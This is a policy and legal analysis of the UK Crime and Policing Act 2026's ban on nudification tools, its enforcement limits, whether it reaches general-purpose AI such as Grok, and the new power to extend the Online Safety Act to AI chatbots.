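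The ban is difficult to enforce against foreign people and companies acting from abroad. A prosecutor could argue that a foreign website supplies its service in England whenever somebody in England uses it, but section 66I does not settle the point. Even if the argument succeeded, the police would have to identify the operator and bring them before an English court.

Levitt accepted that this was a weakness. She told peers that criminal offences typically apply only where prosecutors can establish UK jurisdiction, and that regulation can have a "much wider reach". Bertin agreed that a criminal justice bill was the wrong place to solve the problem, and asked the government to reopen the Online Safety Act instead. Levitt offered to continue the conversation but did not promise to reopen the Act.

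The Online Safety Act already helps indirectly. Now that supplying a tool is a crime, social media services must take down content that supplies or offers one, and search engines must make links to the tools less prominent, as Jones explained in the Commons debate in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). These duties also apply to material about foreign tools. They should make the tools harder to find and reduce their customers somewhat, but anyone who already has a foreign site's address can still visit it.

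### Policing the ban

The Home Office issued guidance for the police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October 2026, three and a half months after the offence took effect. It covers all four new sections and is for chief officers, including those of the specialist forces that police the railways, military sites and civil nuclear sites. The guidance is non-statutory, so it does not add to the offence or change its meaning.

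No prosecution under section 66I appears to have become public by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether any operator has withdrawn a tool from the UK because of the ban. This is not strong evidence that the law has failed, since it had been in force for only five months and investigating an online business can easily take longer.

The ban may lead to few prosecutions, however. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) identifies anonymity, access to platforms' data and international borders as obstacles to prosecuting people over deepfakes. These problems are likely to be worse with suppliers, because the person who shares a fake is often someone the victim knows, whereas a website's operator may be a stranger to her and may have hidden their identity.

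The police have also faced criticism for how they handle simpler cases. On 7 October the campaign group #NotYourPorn, the Centre for Women's Justice and the law firm Leigh Day submitted a super-complaint, a formal procedure for raising systemic problems in policing. #NotYourPorn's *Super-complaint* argues that investigations of image-based abuse are failing victims, based on testimony from more than 100 survivors and data from forces across England and Wales. Refuge, a domestic abuse charity, had welcomed the planned ban for tackling the source of the problem, but warned that conviction rates for intimate image abuse were "woefully low" and called for better training of police and prosecutors.

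In March, Bertin cautioned ministers against announcing that a nudification ban "is done", because this would give victims false hope if the tools remained available. On 2 December, the Ministry of Justice listed "banning nudification tools" among the actions the government had already taken.

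## Whether the rules reach general-purpose AI tools such as Grok

The government's first description of the nudification ban would have left Grok out. Onwurah wrote to Kendall about nudification tools on 9 January 2026. Kendall replied on 12 January that the ban would apply only to apps whose sole purpose was to generate fake nude images without consent, according to MLex's *UK plan to ban nudification tools might leave Grok scope unclear* (2026). Onwurah warned that the ban might not cover multi-purpose systems such as Grok.

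A sole-purpose test would also have been easy to evade. Grok answers questions and writes computer code, so undressing people is not its sole purpose. Even a dedicated undressing app might have escaped the test by adding a tool for brightening photographs.

On 3 February, 48 MPs, including Dinenage, raised the same problem in a letter to Kendall (reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *Preventative regulation for AI-generated sexualised imagery*, 2026). They argued that Ofcom had acted swiftly but only after the harm was done, and that some platforms would not take safety seriously unless the law made them. They also said it was unclear whether the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, had assessed Grok before its launch. They wanted AI-specific legislation requiring companies to make their products safe before release.

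The letter is more persuasive about Grok's own app than about X. X already had a duty to assess the risks of its new feature, so the problem there may have been that X did not comply. No equivalent duty covered image generation in the standalone app.

Neither the clause that ministers published on 23 February nor the Act contains a sole-purpose test. It is unclear whether the criticism caused the change. Grok's many other uses no longer exclude it from the law, but a prosecutor would still have to show that somebody made or supplied it "for use as a generator" of intimate images.

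### Four products under the tool offence

No court is known to have interpreted those words, so any view of how they apply to particular products is an interpretation that judges may not share.

Much depends on the word "for". On a narrow reading, it refers to the use the supplier offers the product for, while on a broad reading it is enough that the supplier knows people will use the product that way and keeps supplying it. The narrow reading is closer to ordinary English, since a shop does not sell kitchen knives for use as weapons even if it knows a few customers will misuse them. But a court must consider "all the circumstances", so a supplier's knowledge of misuse is still relevant evidence.

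**A dedicated undressing app** is the easiest case. Even if customers use it on pictures of themselves, it is still a generator, so its owner would have to rely on the all-reasonable-steps defence. The owner could present blocking celebrities' faces and banning any user whom a victim reported as a serious effort, but these measures would not protect an ordinary woman who did not know that someone had uploaded her photograph. Without a check that the user is the person in the picture, the defence would probably fail.

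An open-weight image model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, is harder to classify if it has been adapted for nudity. If somebody retrains such a model on nude photographs and publishes it with instructions for undressing people, a reasonable person would very likely consider it a generator. But whoever retrained it might say that it was for pictures of imaginary people. This is a serious argument, because the offence concerns fake images of real people. It would be more convincing if the model worked only from written descriptions than if it accepted a photograph of somebody's face.

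The person who adapted the model would have more trouble with the defence. They might argue that a licence forbidding non-consensual images is the best safeguard available for downloadable software, but a prosecutor could reply that the reasonable step was to offer the model through a website with identity checks, or not to publish it.

The company that built the original model is in a better legal position than someone who adapts it, especially if the company removed nude images from the training material. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes the parallel offence for child abuse images as aimed at models that somebody has "optimised" to make such images, which suggests that ministers were thinking mainly of the person who adapts the model there too.

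An ordinary photo editor should fall outside the offence. A skilled user can make a fake nude with one, but if that were enough, almost every image program would count as a generator. An editor might still be covered, because the definition includes anything for "facilitating" the creation of these images and does not require this to be the product's main use. That could matter if the editor had an AI feature that readily removed clothes and its maker left the feature unchanged after repeated complaints. The maker would then need to show that it had taken steps such as blocking nude results, though it could not reasonably police what people do with manual editing tools.

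**Grok as it worked in early January 2026** is the hardest of the four. A prosecutor would do best to treat the image-editing feature, rather than the whole chatbot, as the generator. The feature let people alter photographs of strangers, and xAI kept offering it after the misuse became public. Each day's supply could be judged on what the company knew by then, so the case would be stronger for 10 January than for 29 December.

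xAI could reply that the feature also changed backgrounds and restored old photographs, and that knowing about misuse is different from supplying a product for that use. CCDH's image count would not settle the argument, because it included swimwear and so does not show what share of Grok's images would meet the legal definition.

On balance, the prosecutor would have an arguable case for the second week of January and a weak one for the first day or two. If the court considered the feature a generator, xAI would struggle to prove it had taken all reasonable steps. Until 14 January, X relied on warnings and a paywall that users could easily avoid. xAI could argue that its engineers needed time to build a reliable filter. But the risk was foreseeable, because undressing apps had existed for years, and the company could have switched the feature off in the meantime.

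Prosecutors cannot bring this case, because the offence did not exist until 29 June. A charge over Grok today would depend on how the tool works now and what safeguards it has, and prosecuting a foreign company would also be difficult. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes an organisation guilty of an offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. But this does not apply if all the conduct took place outside the UK, unless the same conduct by the organisation itself would have been an offence.

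Ministers do not seem to have relied on the tool offence to deal with Grok. When Jones presented the bill to the Commons in April, she said the offence was aimed at developers of nudification tools. She named Grok only when discussing the power to extend the Online Safety Act, according to Westminster Brief.

### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act already covered

The Online Safety Act regulates services by what they let people do and has no category for chatbots. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that the Act covers services where users share content with each other, services that search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot can fall into any of these groups.

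A chatbot is outside the Act if it only talks to users one-to-one, does not search multiple websites or databases and cannot generate pornography, according to RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots*. The pornography rule requires the service to check that its users are adults, which does little to help the women in fake images.

The rules can apply arbitrarily to Grok. When Grok's account posted a fake nude on X, X had duties to deal with the picture because X is a service where users share content. Those duties did not apply if a user made the same picture in Grok's own app. Even if a chatbot can search the web, the images it creates without searching are generally out of scope, according to Ofcom.

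The government announced on 16 February that it would bring all AI chatbot providers under the Act's illegal content duties, as Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) reported. In a letter on 2 March, Hanson and Levitt said that work with Ofcom had shown that the Act had an "uneven application" to generative AI. They tabled a new clause that day, which became Lords amendment 367.

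### The power to extend the Act

Amendment 367 is now section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which added section 216A to the Online Safety Act. Section 248 has been in force since Royal Assent on 29 April. It allows the Secretary of State to amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risks to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences.

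An "AI service" is any internet service capable of generating AI content, "no matter what proportion" of its content that is. A general-purpose tool like Grok therefore qualifies regardless of what it is for, which avoids the main difficulty with the tool offence. The power also fits the Grok case because creating and requesting fake intimate images became priority offences in June.

The regulations could give AI companies the same or similar illegal content duties as social media platforms. xAI might then have to assess the risk of Grok producing illegal images, design the service to reduce that risk, and handle complaints. Ministers could also require companies to report child abuse material that their systems generate, and allow Ofcom to demand information and impose fines. The rules could cover foreign services with sufficient links to the UK.

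Some of these duties would need rewriting for chatbots. A duty to take images down quickly makes sense on X, where other people might see them. In a private chat, the user already has the image by the time anyone could remove it, so the useful duty is to stop the tool from producing it. The Home Office, the Ministry of Justice and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology accepted in their *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) that chatbots would need more tailored rules.

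The power covers only illegal material and criminal uses, so regulations could not require Grok to refuse a request to put a woman in a bikini if the resulting image would be lawful.

Section 216A imposes no duties by itself. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) observed that the Act "only lays the groundwork" for regulating AI services. Jones was therefore premature in telling MPs that the amendment meant chatbots such as Grok "will have to proactively remove" illegal intimate images.

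As of early December 2026, ministers do not appear to have made any regulations under section 216A. In October, *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026) still described the Act as applying to user-to-user and search services. Ian Murray, the Minister for Creative Industries, Media and Online Safety, did the same on 16 November in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026). If ministers have made none, the gap that left image generation in Grok's own app outside the Act in January remains open.

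Ministers have a deadline only for reporting. Under section 249, the Secretary of State must give Parliament a progress report by 31 December 2026, unless the government publishes draft regulations in Parliament before then.

### Baroness Kidron's alternatives

Kidron wanted Parliament to put duties directly on AI companies. Her amendment 209 would have made them assess the risk of generative models producing child abuse images and act to reduce that risk within 14 days. The National Crime Agency would have overseen companies outside the Online Safety Act.

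The bill already contained a defence for authorised people who test whether AI models can produce such images, since testing might otherwise be a crime. Kidron called this "permission, not obligation", according to Westminster Brief. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, supported her because the bill banned models designed to make child abuse images but was "silent on general-purpose models" that people could manipulate into making them.

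Hanson had argued at an earlier stage that her approach would put unmanageable burdens on Ofcom and the National Crime Agency and duplicate the Online Safety Act. Parallel Parliament records that Lord Davies, for the Conservatives, sympathised with her aim but asked what standard the assessments would have to meet and what would happen if a company did them superficially. These are fair questions but not a decisive objection, because the Online Safety Act also relies on companies to assess their own risks, with guidance and enforcement from Ofcom.

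Hanson asked Kidron to withdraw the amendment and consider the government's new clause. Kidron answered that officials had told her the clause was meant only for chatbots, and that they could not confirm it covered the underlying models. The final wording is broader than she feared, since it includes any internet service that can generate AI content. But a model that people download and run offline is not obviously an internet service, so part of her concern remains. Her own amendment covered only images of children, so it would not have directly protected the women whom Grok's users targeted.

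Kidron had more success with separate amendments on chatbots. On 18 March, peers voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. Ministers opposed the offence in the Commons, and the final Act does not contain it. In its place, the government offered measures including the duty to publish a progress report.

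Jones told MPs that regulation would be more proportionate than a new crime and easier to apply to companies abroad. She also said that Kidron's amendments would have missed both AI toys and image generators that make non-consensual pictures of women, whereas the government's power could cover them. Her point about image generators is strong in a debate prompted by Grok, but the power cannot protect anyone until ministers use it.

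Dinenage objected that the government was focusing on removing illegal content when companies should prevent harm in the first place. According to Parallel Parliament, she told MPs that in aircraft design "we do not wait until after the plane has crashed" to consider safety. Her objection understates what section 216A can do, since it expressly allows rules about how companies design their AI services. Her criticism is more accurate about chatbots that are addictive or manipulative but produce nothing illegal, because the power does not cover those harms.

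### Objections to the power

Section 216A is a Henry VIII power, which means ministers can use it to change an Act of Parliament. Both Houses must approve the regulations but cannot amend them. Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises the Online Safety Act Network, said this power and another in a bill on children's wellbeing could together add the equivalent of a third of the Online Safety Act (Yan, 2026, *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*).

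Woods also called the result a "partial solution". The clause had to fit within a bill about crime, so it could cover only illegal activity, although chatbots also raise concerns about mental health and addiction. Other critics told Yan that limited scrutiny would make it easier for technology companies to challenge the rules or lobby a handful of ministers. Elena Martellozzo, a criminologist, was less worried, saying the amendments were tied to specific harms and not "a blank cheque".

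The three departments justified the power in their memorandum by saying that they needed to consult before settling the details, and that regulations would be quicker than waiting for another suitable bill. The first reason is sound, because rules written for social media do not fit chatbots well. The second looks weaker after seven months without any apparent regulations. In that time Parliament could at least have begun to examine a separate bill, which it could have amended.

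Some lawyers were more concerned about the burden on developers. Lauro Fava, of the law firm Pinsent Masons, said in the firm's *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’* that tailored chatbot rules would add complexity to an Act that was already too prescriptive. Ministers can limit that burden by exempting some kinds of AI service or applying certain duties only above a threshold. But an exemption based on size alone would be risky, because a small company can run a tool that makes fake nudes as easily as a large one can.
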